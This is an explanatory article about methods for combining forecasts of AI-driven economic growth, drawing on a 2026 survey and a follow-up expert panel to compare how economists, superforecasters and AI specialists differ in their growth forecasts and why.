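# How to combine forecasts of AI-driven growth when economists, generalist forecasters and AI specialists disagree

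## What is being forecast, and what does it mean to combine forecasts?

Combining forecasts means merging several people's predictions of the same quantity into one. Meteorologists, macroeconomists and engineers who assess risk all do this, mostly for quantities they can soon check. Forecasts of how much transformative AI will raise economic growth will take much longer to check. Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by doing most of the work that people now do. No past economy has had such a technology, so every forecaster has to extrapolate from something else, and people with different training extrapolate from different things.

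The largest collection of such forecasts is the 2026 growth survey, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, people who work on AI, proven generalist forecasters and members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050.

### Growth and total factor productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, so it rises only when output rises. Growth here means the compound annual growth rate of real GDP over five years, which is the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total growth. For example, if real GDP grows by 2.5% in one year and 2.9% in the next, it grows by 5.47% in total, and the annualised rate is 2.70%.

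Small differences in the growth rate matter because growth compounds. At a rate of g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or about 28 years at 2.5% and about 20 years at 3.5%. Karger and colleagues calculate that a gap of roughly this size would put US real GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion on the faster path and $43.7 trillion on the slower one, a difference of 25%. US growth last exceeded 3.5% over a ten-year period in 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's short summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some writers on transformative AI discuss rates of around 30% a year, at which output would double in under three years.

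A lasting rise in the growth rate is different from a one-time rise in the level of output. Suppose AI makes the economy 5% more productive over five years and then adds nothing more. Measured growth rises by about one percentage point during those years, then falls back. Someone who expects this and someone who expects a permanent extra point could give the same forecast for 2030 and very different ones for 2050.

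Total factor productivity (TFP) is the efficiency with which an economy turns labour and capital into output. In the standard accounting, economists measure TFP growth as the output growth that remains after subtracting the growth of capital and of labour, each multiplied by its share of national income. If an economy's output grows by 2.5% a year, its capital by 3% and its hours worked by 0.5%, and capital earns a third of income, then capital contributes 1 point and labour about 0.3, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.2%. The split is useful in arguments about AI because AI could push the parts in opposite directions. Building data centres adds capital, better research methods raise TFP, and people leaving work reduce labour. For scale, Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points to annual TFP growth.

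### Percentiles and scenarios

A single number doesn't show how sure a forecaster is, so survey designers often ask for her 10th, 50th (median) and 90th percentiles. She thinks growth has a 10% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 90% chance of falling below the third. Someone who answers 1%, 2.5% and 5% therefore puts an 80% probability on growth between 1% and 5%.

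Three numbers give little information about the far ends of the probability distribution. That same forecaster might think growth would stop near 6% if it passed 5%, or she might think 25% is possible. To estimate her whole distribution, an analyst has to fit a curve through the three points, and her apparent views on explosive growth then depend largely on which curve the analyst chooses.

Forecasts also differ in what they assume. An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including the forecaster's doubts about how fast AI will improve. A conditional forecast assumes a stated scenario. Karger and colleagues wrote three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and asked respondents to forecast growth under each and to estimate the probability of each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI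 systems can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms, regulators and customers would allow their use.

Unconditional and scenario forecasts constrain each other, because expected growth overall must equal the average of expected growth in each scenario, weighted by that scenario's probability. This rule is exact for means but only approximate for medians, so Karger and colleagues enforced it loosely. They wrote to respondents whose answers looked inconsistent, and dropped an answer only if the unconditional forecast still lay outside the range of that person's scenario forecasts.

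Two people can follow the rule and reach the same total while disagreeing about how likely the rapid scenario is and how much it would raise growth. Suppose Anna gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 3% if it happens and 2.2% if it does not. Ben gives it a 5% chance but expects 12% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Both expect about 2.5% overall, though Anna thinks powerful AI is much more likely than Ben does and expects it to raise growth far less. An analyst who only averaged their overall forecasts would miss this disagreement.

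### Who is forecasting

A forecast of growth under advanced AI includes both a forecast about technology and one about economics, and the three expert groups in the 2026 growth survey have expertise relevant to different parts of it.

The 69 economists mostly publish on growth and technological change or on AI. They claim to know how economies have absorbed earlier general-purpose technologies, and many of them wrote that electricity and the personal computer took decades to visibly affect productivity.

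The AI specialists in the sample, whom Karger and colleagues call "AI experts", are 27 research and engineering staff at AI companies and 25 people who work on AI policy. They can claim to know what current systems do, how fast those systems are improving and what is in development. Few of them study how the spread of a technology affects national output.

The survey includes 38 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy. Most finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored in the 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They claim no special knowledge of AI or macroeconomics. They have a tested skill at turning mixed evidence into probabilities, but the tests covered far shorter periods than the decades at issue here.

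The three groups gave nearly the same median for unconditional growth to 2030 and drew apart on the rapid scenario and on the extremes.

### Scoring a probability

It takes many forecasts to show whether a forecaster's probabilities are good, because an event she called 20% likely can happen without proving her wrong. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events she calls 20% likely will happen, and her 80% intervals will contain the true value about 80% of the time.

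Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster who always quotes the historical frequency will be calibrated but tell nobody anything new. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore argue that forecasts should be as sharp (concentrated) as possible while staying calibrated.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best score she can expect only by reporting what she really believes. The Brier score is the best-known example. In its simplest form it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. Suppose the question is whether US growth will exceed 3% over 2025–2029, and a forecaster privately believes the chance is 20%. Her options look like this:

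| Probability she reports | Penalty if growth stays at or below 3% | Penalty if growth exceeds 3% | Penalty she should expect, given her 20% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

She gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting her true belief, whatever it is. This would not hold if the scorer used the gap without squaring it. Her honest answer would then get an average penalty of 0.32 and an answer of 0% only 0.20, so she would do better to claim a certainty she lacks.

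The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and it penalizes underestimating the probability of rare events much more severely than the Brier score does. Suppose one forecaster gives growth above 10% a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms, are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who had called the event impossible would score minus infinity. The expert groups differ most about extreme outcomes, so the choice of scoring rule determines how much those differences count.

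For a quantity like growth, the continuous ranked probability score covers the whole distribution by adding up Brier penalties over every possible threshold (growth above 1%, above 1.1% and so on). All of these rules need an outcome, and growth in the late 2040s won't be known for more than twenty years.

### Formulas and conversations

Methods for combining forecasts fall into two families. In mathematical combination, the forecasters submit their answers and an analyst merges the answers with a formula. For point forecasts, the formula may be a mean or a median. For probabilities, the main choices are the linear pool, which is a weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, which is a weighted geometric average rescaled to sum to one. An analyst can also average the forecasters' 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, each separately. Weights may be equal, or they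 may depend on how well each expert did on test questions with known answers. Karger and colleagues used mathematical combination when they took the median of each percentile within each group.

In behavioural combination, the forecasters do some of the merging themselves. They see one another's numbers and reasons, argue, and revise their forecasts. The loosest form is a face-to-face meeting that ends in an agreed figure. The Delphi method is stricter, with people forecasting anonymously over several rounds and getting feedback on the group's answers and reasons between rounds.

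The choice between combining forecasts by formula and by discussion depends mainly on whether the forecasters can learn from each other. Through discussion, an economist can learn about a capability she has not heard of, and an engineer can learn why output in one sector can hold back the rest. A formula cannot teach them either. But discussion can also pull people towards the views of the most senior or most stubborn member, and a group that has talked itself into agreement may have lost information that its members held at the start. Many projects use both methods. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts, debated them and revised them. They still disagreed, so the organisers summarised the results with medians.

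### Why averaging works, and when a panel splits

Averaging helps when forecasters err in different directions. If one forecaster says 2% and another 4%, and growth turns out to be 3.5%, they miss by 1.5 points and 0.5 points, or 1 point on average. Their mean of 3% misses by only half a point. Had growth been 5%, both forecasts would have been too low, and the mean would have missed by 2 points, the same as their average miss. The review *Forecasting* (2020) credits Larrick and Soll with the term "bracketing" for cases where the truth lies between the forecasts. Averaging never does worse than the average forecaster, and with some bracketing it can do much better.

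For squared errors there is an exact identity:

(mean forecast − truth)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of the members' forecasts

Variance cannot be negative, so the squared error of the mean can never exceed the members' average squared error. But a more diverse panel is not necessarily more accurate, because a panel usually spreads out because the question is hard, and hard questions also raise the members' average error. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that in forecasts of US output from the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters, the error of the mean was larger when the spread was wider.

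Averaging forecasts improves accuracy less than its reputation suggests, at least among professional economists. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, analysed 15,455 forecasting contests from the same survey, with an average of 35 economists in each. The mean and the median were each off by about 20%, compared with about 22% for a randomly chosen member and 15% for the winner of each contest. The mean beat most of the panel in only 67% of contests. The median is always at least as accurate as half the panel, because when it is too high, the forecasts above it are even further off, and likewise when it is too low.

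Combining forecasts appeared to help more in the XPT. Once 38 of its questions had known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation. The two measures are not directly comparable, but part of the difference probably comes from who was on the panels, since economists who read the same data releases and use similar models tend to miss in the same direction.

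Suppose each forecast equals the truth, plus an error b that everyone on the panel shares, plus independent personal noise with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the mean of n forecasts is then b² + σ²/n. If σ is one percentage point, averaging 25 forecasts cuts the noise to 0.2 points and averaging 100 cuts it to 0.1, but adding forecasters does not reduce the shared error. In a version of this comparison, Reia and Fontanari replaced the real economists with simulated forecasters who had no shared error, and the simulated crowd beat most of its members in nearly every contest.

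When a panel splits into camps, the members of each camp share an error. If that error is b₁ in one camp, which makes up a fraction w of the panel, and b₂ in the other, the mean of a large panel misses by about w·b₁ + (1 − w)·b₂. Adding more people in the same proportions doesn't reduce this error. Suppose half of a panel of 100 expects growth of 2.5% and half expects 10%. Their mean is 6.25%, which none of them believes, and if either camp is right, the mean is wrong by 3.75 points. The mean still has a smaller expected squared error than a member picked at random, but a finance ministry that planned for 6.25% would be badly prepared for both of the futures its advisers think plausible. The median doesn't solve this, because adding one person to either camp moves it to that camp's forecast.

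An analyst can reduce the noise in a panel by adding people so that their errors cancel, but when the panel is split into camps, she has to decide how much weight to give each one. Headcount is a poor basis for those weights. A plain average over the expert respondents in the 2026 growth survey would weight the groups by their size (69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters), which reflects only how many people were left after recruitment and screening.

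## How far apart are the groups' forecasts of growth?

For the rest of this decade, economists, superforecasters and AI specialists expect almost the same growth. For the late 2040s, economists and superforecasters still roughly agree, even when they assume that AI will advance very fast. On that assumption, AI specialists expect growth about 50% higher than economists do, and they disagree with one another more than with the economists. Published models of AI's effect on growth give estimates that differ much more than the groups' forecasts do.

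### Who answered the 2026 growth survey

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) finished the questionnaire. The team removed those who did not meet its entry criteria, which left 69 economists and 52 AI specialists. It recruited superforecasters through its own contacts, and 38 of the 54 it approached took part. Another 401 participants came from an online panel of the American public, out of 1,395 invited.

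To qualify for the sample, an economist normally needed a doctorate, a job as an economist in an OECD country, and either 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. The team also invited a list of famous economists, including every Nobel laureate in the subject. The people on that list were 11% of the economists invited, but only two of them are in the sample. Of the other 67 economists in the sample, 43 work on growth and technological change and 24 on the economics of AI.

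AI companies were the hardest place to recruit. The team sent about 450 invitations to staff at the developers of leading models and about 1,750 to staff at heavily funded AI firms (with some overlap), but only 30 people finished. That is a completion rate of between 1% and 2%, compared with nearly 5% for researchers at American think tanks who work on AI policy. We should therefore worry most about selection in the group whose forecasts stand out most.

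Experts earned $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, superforecasters earned $60 an hour on the same terms, and members of the public got a flat $30, later $40. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Extra prizes, including ten of $500 for experts, went to the people who wrote the best explanations. No payment depended on accuracy, which is understandable when the answer is 25 years away, but respondents therefore lost no money by guessing carelessly about 2050.

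A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answer would forecast differently from those who don't. There is some evidence on this for economists. Those who took part were younger and more European than those invited. Of the participants, 60% were in Europe, against 41% of the invitation list, and 26% had more than 20 years of experience, against 57% of the list. Karger and colleagues therefore gave underrepresented kinds of economist more weight, so that the sample matched the list on experience and continent. The most heavily weighted economist counts almost 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

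Reweighting left the economists' median unconditional forecast at 2.5% but lowered their rapid-scenario forecast for 2045–2049 from 4.0% to 3.5%. Economists with long careers and jobs in North America evidently expect less from powerful AI than their younger European colleagues do. Reweighting can't correct for traits that a CV doesn't show, such as interest in AI, and these seem likely to affect who gives up a working day to forecast AI's effects. The team has so far reweighted only the economists, so the other groups' results describe the participants, not the wider populations they came from.

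### The medians

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth in per cent, with the group's median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets. After consistency checks, these figures come from about 65 economists, 47 AI specialists, 35 superforecasters and between 260 and 300 members of the public.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
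|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5 (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5 (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0 (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI specialists | 2.5 (1.2 to 4.4) | 3.7 (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.0 (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3 (2.3 to 9.3) |
| General public | 2.4 (1.0 to 3.9) | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5 (2.5 to 7.1) |

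The four medians in the first column are all 2.5%, perhaps partly because the questionnaire supplied past growth figures along with the question. US growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and people who see a number before they estimate a similar one tend to stay near it. But starting from the historical average is also good forecasting practice, and superforecasters gave the historical trend as their main reason. The survey results don't distinguish between these two explanations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than four matching medians would normally be.

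Professional forecasters at official bodies and private firms expect slower growth than the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed. Of the nine such forecasts the paper compares for 2025–2029, eight lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. The two comparable forecasts for 2045–2049, 1.3% and 1.6%, are around a full point below the surveyed economists. That gap is bigger than any between the groups' unconditional medians. What "economists" expect therefore depends on whether they are academics who study technology or institutions that publish budget and growth projections.

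Institutional forecasts may be rising. The average estimate of US productivity growth among professional economists surveyed by Consensus Economics rose from about 1.2% in August 2025 to about 1.7% in the next survey that asked the question. Consensus Economics attributes the rise to higher forecasts of GDP growth, especially for 2028–2038, and mentions hopes of a productivity boom from AI.

The rapid scenario raises every group's median growth forecast for 2045–2049, by 1 percentage point for economists, 1.5 for superforecasters and 2.3 for AI specialists. At 5.3% a year, the economy would double in a little over 13 years.

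AI specialists also forecast higher growth than the other two groups in the milder scenarios. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, their median forecast for 2045–2049 is 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for economists and 2.2% for superforecasters. If progress is moderate, it is 4.0%, compared with 2.8% and 2.6%. AI specialists expect more growth under moderate progress than economists expect under rapid progress.

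AI specialists' unconditional forecast of 3.0% looks oddly low given their scenario forecasts. A rough check is to weight each group's three scenario medians by the average probabilities the group gave the scenarios. This gives about 2.6% for economists and for superforecasters, close to their stated 2.5%, but about 3.7% for AI specialists. Medians don't have to add up in this way, particularly in a group with a long upper tail, so the mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. But rebuilding the forecasts this way widens the gap between AI specialists and economists from half a point to more than a point. Choosing between the stated and rebuilt forecasts therefore matters more than most choices of how to weight the groups.

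In the rapid scenario, economists and AI specialists gave the same median forecast for growth in total factor productivity in the late 2040s, 2.5% a year, although their GDP forecasts differ by 1.8 percentage points. If both groups' forecasts are consistent, the difference must come from capital or labour, and AI specialists expect a slightly smaller labour force than economists do. With a capital share of one third and no growth in labour, the economists' figures imply that the capital stock grows by about 3% a year, and the AI specialists' figures imply more than 8%. A huge build-up of machines and data centres could produce the faster rate, but respondents may also have answered the two questions separately without checking that their answers were consistent.

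### Disagreement inside the groups

The groups' medians don't show how much forecasts vary within each group. In the rapid scenario for 2045–2049, the middle half of economists gave median forecasts between 3.0% and 4.5%, and the middle half of superforecasters between 2.6% and 5.0%. For AI specialists, the range was 3.1% to 10.0%. The most cautious quarter of AI specialists therefore gave forecasts similar to those of many economists, while the most optimistic quarter expected annual growth of 10% or more. At 10%, the economy doubles about every seven years.

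The 90th percentiles spread out in the same way. The middle half of AI specialists put theirs between 5.2% and 15.9%, compared with 5.0% to 10.0% for economists and 5.0% to 11.9% for superforecasters. So around a quarter of economists and superforecasters take double-digit growth seriously as a possibility, and they differ from their colleagues by more than economists as a group differ from superforecasters.

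The medians are uncertain because the samples are small. To estimate this uncertainty, the survey team randomly resampled each group's members 3,000 times and recomputed the median each time. For growth in 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, the resulting 95% intervals are 3.0% to 4.0% for economists, 2.8% to 5.0% for superforecasters and 3.5% to 7.0% for AI specialists. The superforecasters' interval contains the economists' entire interval. The AI specialists' interval overlaps the upper half of the economists', so the growth survey alone leaves the size of the gap between those two groups very uncertain. The intervals reflect only sampling variation within each group and do not account for the 97% of invited experts who did not take part.

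### The same questions put to a second panel

A second survey gives a better test of which gaps are stable. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a standing group about AI every month. Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, its members answered a shortened version of the growth survey with the same scenarios. The respondents were 54 economists, 126 AI specialists from industry and policy, 54 superforecasters, 706 members of the public and 51 computer scientists, a group the growth survey did not include.

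The comparison below covers the two surveys' forecasts for 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario. Brackets here show the range of the middle half of respondents' median forecasts.

| Group | 2026 growth survey | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5 (3.0 to 4.5) | 4.0 (3.1 to 5.6) |
| Superforecasters | 4.0 (2.6 to 5.0) | 3.4 (2.5 to 5.1) |
| AI specialists | 5.3 (3.1 to 10.0) | 6.0 (3.7 to 11.1) |
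| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 5.5 (3.8 to 10.0) |
| General public | 4.5 (3.1 to 7.0) | 5.0 (3.5 to 7.8) |

Economists' forecasts were half a point lower than superforecasters' in the growth survey but 0.6 points higher in LEAP, so neither order deserves much trust. The gap in the growth survey also depends on reweighting, without which the economists' median would have matched the superforecasters' 4.0%. For 2025–2029, though, superforecasters expected slightly more growth from rapid progress than economists did in both surveys, by 0.4 points in one and 0.5 in the other.

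AI specialists forecast faster growth than the other two groups in both panels. They were 1.8 points above economists in the growth survey and 2 points above them in LEAP. Their 10th and 90th percentiles in LEAP were 2.0% and 10.1%, compared with 1.9% and 7.1% for economists and 0.9% and 6.6% for superforecasters. LEAP's economists and AI specialists therefore almost agreed on how low growth could be, and nearly all their disagreement was about how high it could be.

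Computer scientists' forecasts are similar to those of AI specialists, but higher for the near term. In the rapid scenario for 2025–2029, their median was 5.0%, against 4.0% for AI specialists, 3.5% for superforecasters and 3.0% for economists. They are also the only group in either survey whose unconditional forecast for those years, 3.0%, differs from the others by half a point.

LEAP's members also gave the rapid scenario higher odds. The median economist in LEAP put it at 20%, twice the figure in the growth survey. The gap could be due to timing, because the growth survey started four months earlier, or to the choice of panelists, because LEAP's economists specialise in AI and most of the growth survey's do not.

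The median forecast for "experts" as a whole depends on how many of them come from each group. With all the experts in each survey pooled, the median forecast of growth in the rapid scenario for 2045–2049 is 4.0% in the growth survey and 5.0% in LEAP. Part of the difference arises because economists and AI specialists both had higher medians in LEAP. But economists also made up 57% of the experts in the growth survey and only 23% in LEAP, and a pool with fewer economists has a higher median. Neither survey's proportions reflect a judgment about who knows more.

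LEAP asked about growth again between 16 June and 7 July 2026, this time for groups of countries. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, against a recent trend of about 2%, and saw a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Both forecasts cover all of LEAP's experts together, so they mix the groups as before. The 5% median matches the 5.0% that the panel gave for the United States in February.

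The panel's median forecast for emerging and developing economies was annual growth of close to 6%, even with rapid AI progress. These countries grew by nearly 6% a year in the 2000s and by 4.4% in 2025, so the forecast implies that rapid AI progress would only return them to their earlier pace. Some respondents reasoned that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, so workers in poor countries could no longer use it to move into more productive jobs, as they have in the past. A forecast of American growth under transformative AI is therefore a poor guide to world growth.

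### The wider range of published estimates

Published estimates of AI's effect cover a far wider range than the survey medians. Most of the low ones start from the tasks that AI can already do. The basic calculation multiplies the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average cost saving on that activity. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that account for 5% of output, productivity would rise by 0.75%, adding less than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over ten years. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of about 0.07 percentage points a year comes from a more careful version of this reasoning. Karger and colleagues attribute the low figure to Acemoglu's judgment that most of the tasks exposed to AI are of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both.

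Other economists use similar methods and get larger numbers by assuming wider adoption. Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimated in a 2024 OECD study that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Their model allows for the drag from sectors that AI hardly touches, which take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. A later OECD estimate for the countries most exposed to AI is that labour productivity growth would rise by 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024) put the gain in annual TFP growth at 0.5 to 1.3 points, but say it will probably fade unless AI also automates the production of new ideas. Arnon's 2025 projection with the Wharton Budget Model is at the bottom of the range, with AI making GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. In that projection, AI adds less than 0.04 points a year to productivity growth in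 the long run.

The surveyed economists' forecasts fall in the middle of these. Their unconditional forecasts of TFP growth are 1.2% for 2025–2029 and 1.5% for 2045–2049, about 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points above the recent rate of just under 1%. The increase may not all come from AI, but it is several times what Acemoglu expects and close to the OECD's first estimate. Acemoglu's often-quoted figure therefore poorly represents the views of economists who work on technology.

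The high estimates come from models in which AI replaces human labour almost everywhere, including in research. More output then pays for more machines, which do more research and raise output further. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed such models, and in some of them the growth rate rises without limit. In Korinek's 2024 model of an economy where AI outperforms most workers, productivity growth could exceed 18% a year, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which later funded the 2026 growth survey, defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even if someone develops AI that can substitute broadly for human labour.

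Much of the gap between 0.07 points and 30% comes from different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu considers the next decade of adoption, with tools like today's. The explosive-growth models assume machines that can do nearly any job. Karger and colleagues note that the two sides partly agree about the mechanisms but apply them to very different technologies. Averaging these estimates would combine predictions about the effects of different kinds of AI.

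The survey's rapid scenario removes much of that difference by asking everyone to assume AI close to the kind Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind. The median economist and the median superforecaster still gave growth in 2045–2049 only a 10% chance of exceeding 7%. The horizons differ, so a takeoff after 2050 would be consistent with both Erdil and Besiroglu and the survey forecasts. Respondents also had to allow for slow adoption. Even so, it is hard to see how someone who made that forecast could also accept the explosive-growth models as a good description of the scenario's economy.

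The most optimistic quarter of AI specialists come closest to those models. In the rapid scenario, they gave at least a 10% chance to growth of about 16% a year or more, a rate that would double the economy in under five years. That quarter is about a dozen people in the growth survey and about thirty in LEAP.

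## What exactly do the groups disagree about?

Two people may forecast different growth because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they expect the same AI to affect the economy differently. Anyone combining their forecasts needs to know which. If they disagree about AI, news about AI should bring their forecasts closer together, and the forecasts of people who build it deserve extra weight. If they disagree about the economy, they could both see the AI systems they expected arrive on schedule and still disagree about growth.

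### The case that they disagree about AI

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points. Cunningham, an economist, concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In Cunningham's view, forecasters largely agree about AI's current economic impact, how fast firms adopt technology and how readily AI can replace human services, but disagree about how fast AI will improve.

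The estimates rest on very different assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of American tasks that other researchers judged AI could affect, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. That gives 4.6% of all tasks, with labour costs falling by 27% on each. Economists at the IMF and the European Central Bank used the same framework for Europe and estimated gains of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year. Korinek and Suh's estimate of 18% growth comes from a model in which AI learns to do every task within 20 years. Growth doesn't take off in their business-as-usual case, which uses the same model but puts no upper limit on how complex tasks can be.

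In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, the research group Epoch AI criticizes economists for often basing forecasts of AI's reach on what it can do at the time. In 2012, for example, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had moved towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. He extrapolated from their answers and concluded that the rest would take a century or longer.

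But Cunningham's estimates come from models, and modellers don't always believe their models' results. Epoch AI's GATE model produces growth of 30% a year by 2035 at its default settings, yet its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect growth that fast in the United States over the next ten years. Comparing models can therefore show why their results differ, but finding out why people disagree requires asking them.

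### How Karger and colleagues split the variance

Karger and colleagues did ask, and concluded that Cunningham was wrong. Each respondent had given 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, once unconditionally and once for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each set of three, which gave them a mean and a variance for each respondent's forecast in both cases.

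They next combined the slow and moderate scenarios into a single "not rapid" scenario and worked out the respondent's mean for it from her other answers. This is possible because her overall mean must equal the probability-weighted average of her scenario means. A similar equation gives the variance.

Finally, they pooled the group's forecasts. This is equivalent to drawing a scenario at random using the group's average probabilities, then a forecaster, with better odds for those who thought that scenario likely, and then a growth rate from that forecaster's distribution for the scenario. For economists' forecasts of 2025–2029, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The table splits its variance into four parts, shown as percentages of the total.

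| Where the variance comes from | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | AI specialists, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own doubt about growth, given the scenario | 78.7 | 75.3 | 78.3 | 65.1 |
| Forecasters expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16.1 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 31.1 |
| Each forecaster's own doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
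| Forecasters giving the scenarios different odds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Most of the variance comes from individual forecasters' own uncertainty. A typical economist would be unsure about growth even if she knew how fast AI would progress. Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between forecasters. In economists' forecasts to 2030, disagreement about growth within a given scenario contributes about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about how likely each scenario is.

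AI specialists disagree among themselves about growth in the late 2040s much more than economists do. Their disagreement over growth in a given scenario accounts for 31.1% of the variance in growth, a larger share than among economists. Their total variance is also slightly larger, so this disagreement is about 1.8 times as large in absolute terms. Specialists also differ widely over how likely each scenario is. The middle half of them put the chance of slow progress between 16.5% and 60%, and the chance of rapid progress between 5% and 20%. But their different odds for rapid progress account for only 0.4% of the variance in growth.

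This calculation covers disagreement within each group, but a simpler one gives a similar answer for the gap between groups. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and AI specialists 16.1%. Weighting the economists' median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 by the AI specialists' probabilities gives about 2.6%, the same as using the economists' own probabilities. Keeping the economists' probabilities but using the AI specialists' median growth forecasts raises the result to about 3.6%. The computer scientists in LEAP gave rapid progress a lower median probability than its economists did (15% against 20%), yet they expected faster growth if it happened.

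### Why the odds matter so little

The 0.3% follows from a formula in which the variance due to different odds equals the variance of the forecasters' probabilities for the rapid scenario, multiplied by the square of the growth gap between that scenario and the others. The published shares imply that economists put this gap at about one percentage point for 2025–2029. An economist who raises her probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20%, moving from the bottom quarter of the group to the top quarter, raises her growth forecast by only 0.13 points. Even if every economist were certain which scenario would happen, and 14% were certain of the rapid one, different odds would account for only 5.1% of the variance.

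So economists' views about AI hardly affect their growth forecasts because they think even rapid progress would add little to growth. The same method gives a different answer for people who expect it to add a lot, as Karger and colleagues illustrate with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A expects growth of 8% under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 40% chance. Forecaster B expects 6% and 2.4%, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance. Their different odds of rapid progress account for 11% of the variance, and their different growth forecasts for the same scenario account for only 3%. Cunningham's thesis would hold for a panel of people like A and B.

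### Does this settle the dispute?

Some evidence for Karger and colleagues' view doesn't depend on fitted curves. Economists who put above-median odds on rapid progress forecast only slightly faster growth than the rest, and the two sets of forecasts overlap heavily. The median economist in LEAP thought the rapid scenario twice as likely as the median economist in the growth survey did, but the median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both panels. The comparison between panels is only suggestive, because they contained different people.

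The team acknowledges that the scenarios are vague. Each one combines research, coding and creative work with robotics, so two people who both assume "rapid" progress may picture different AI capabilities. One may also imagine AI just past the threshold while the other imagines AI far beyond it. In either case, their disagreement about AI would appear in the table as a disagreement about the economy. The team thinks this effect is small because respondents who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress on cognitive tasks and slower progress on robots.

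Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, since economists disagree widely about which of the two is more likely. Median growth forecasts to 2030 differ by only 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so by a rough calculation, merging them moves about 1% of the variance into the wrong row.

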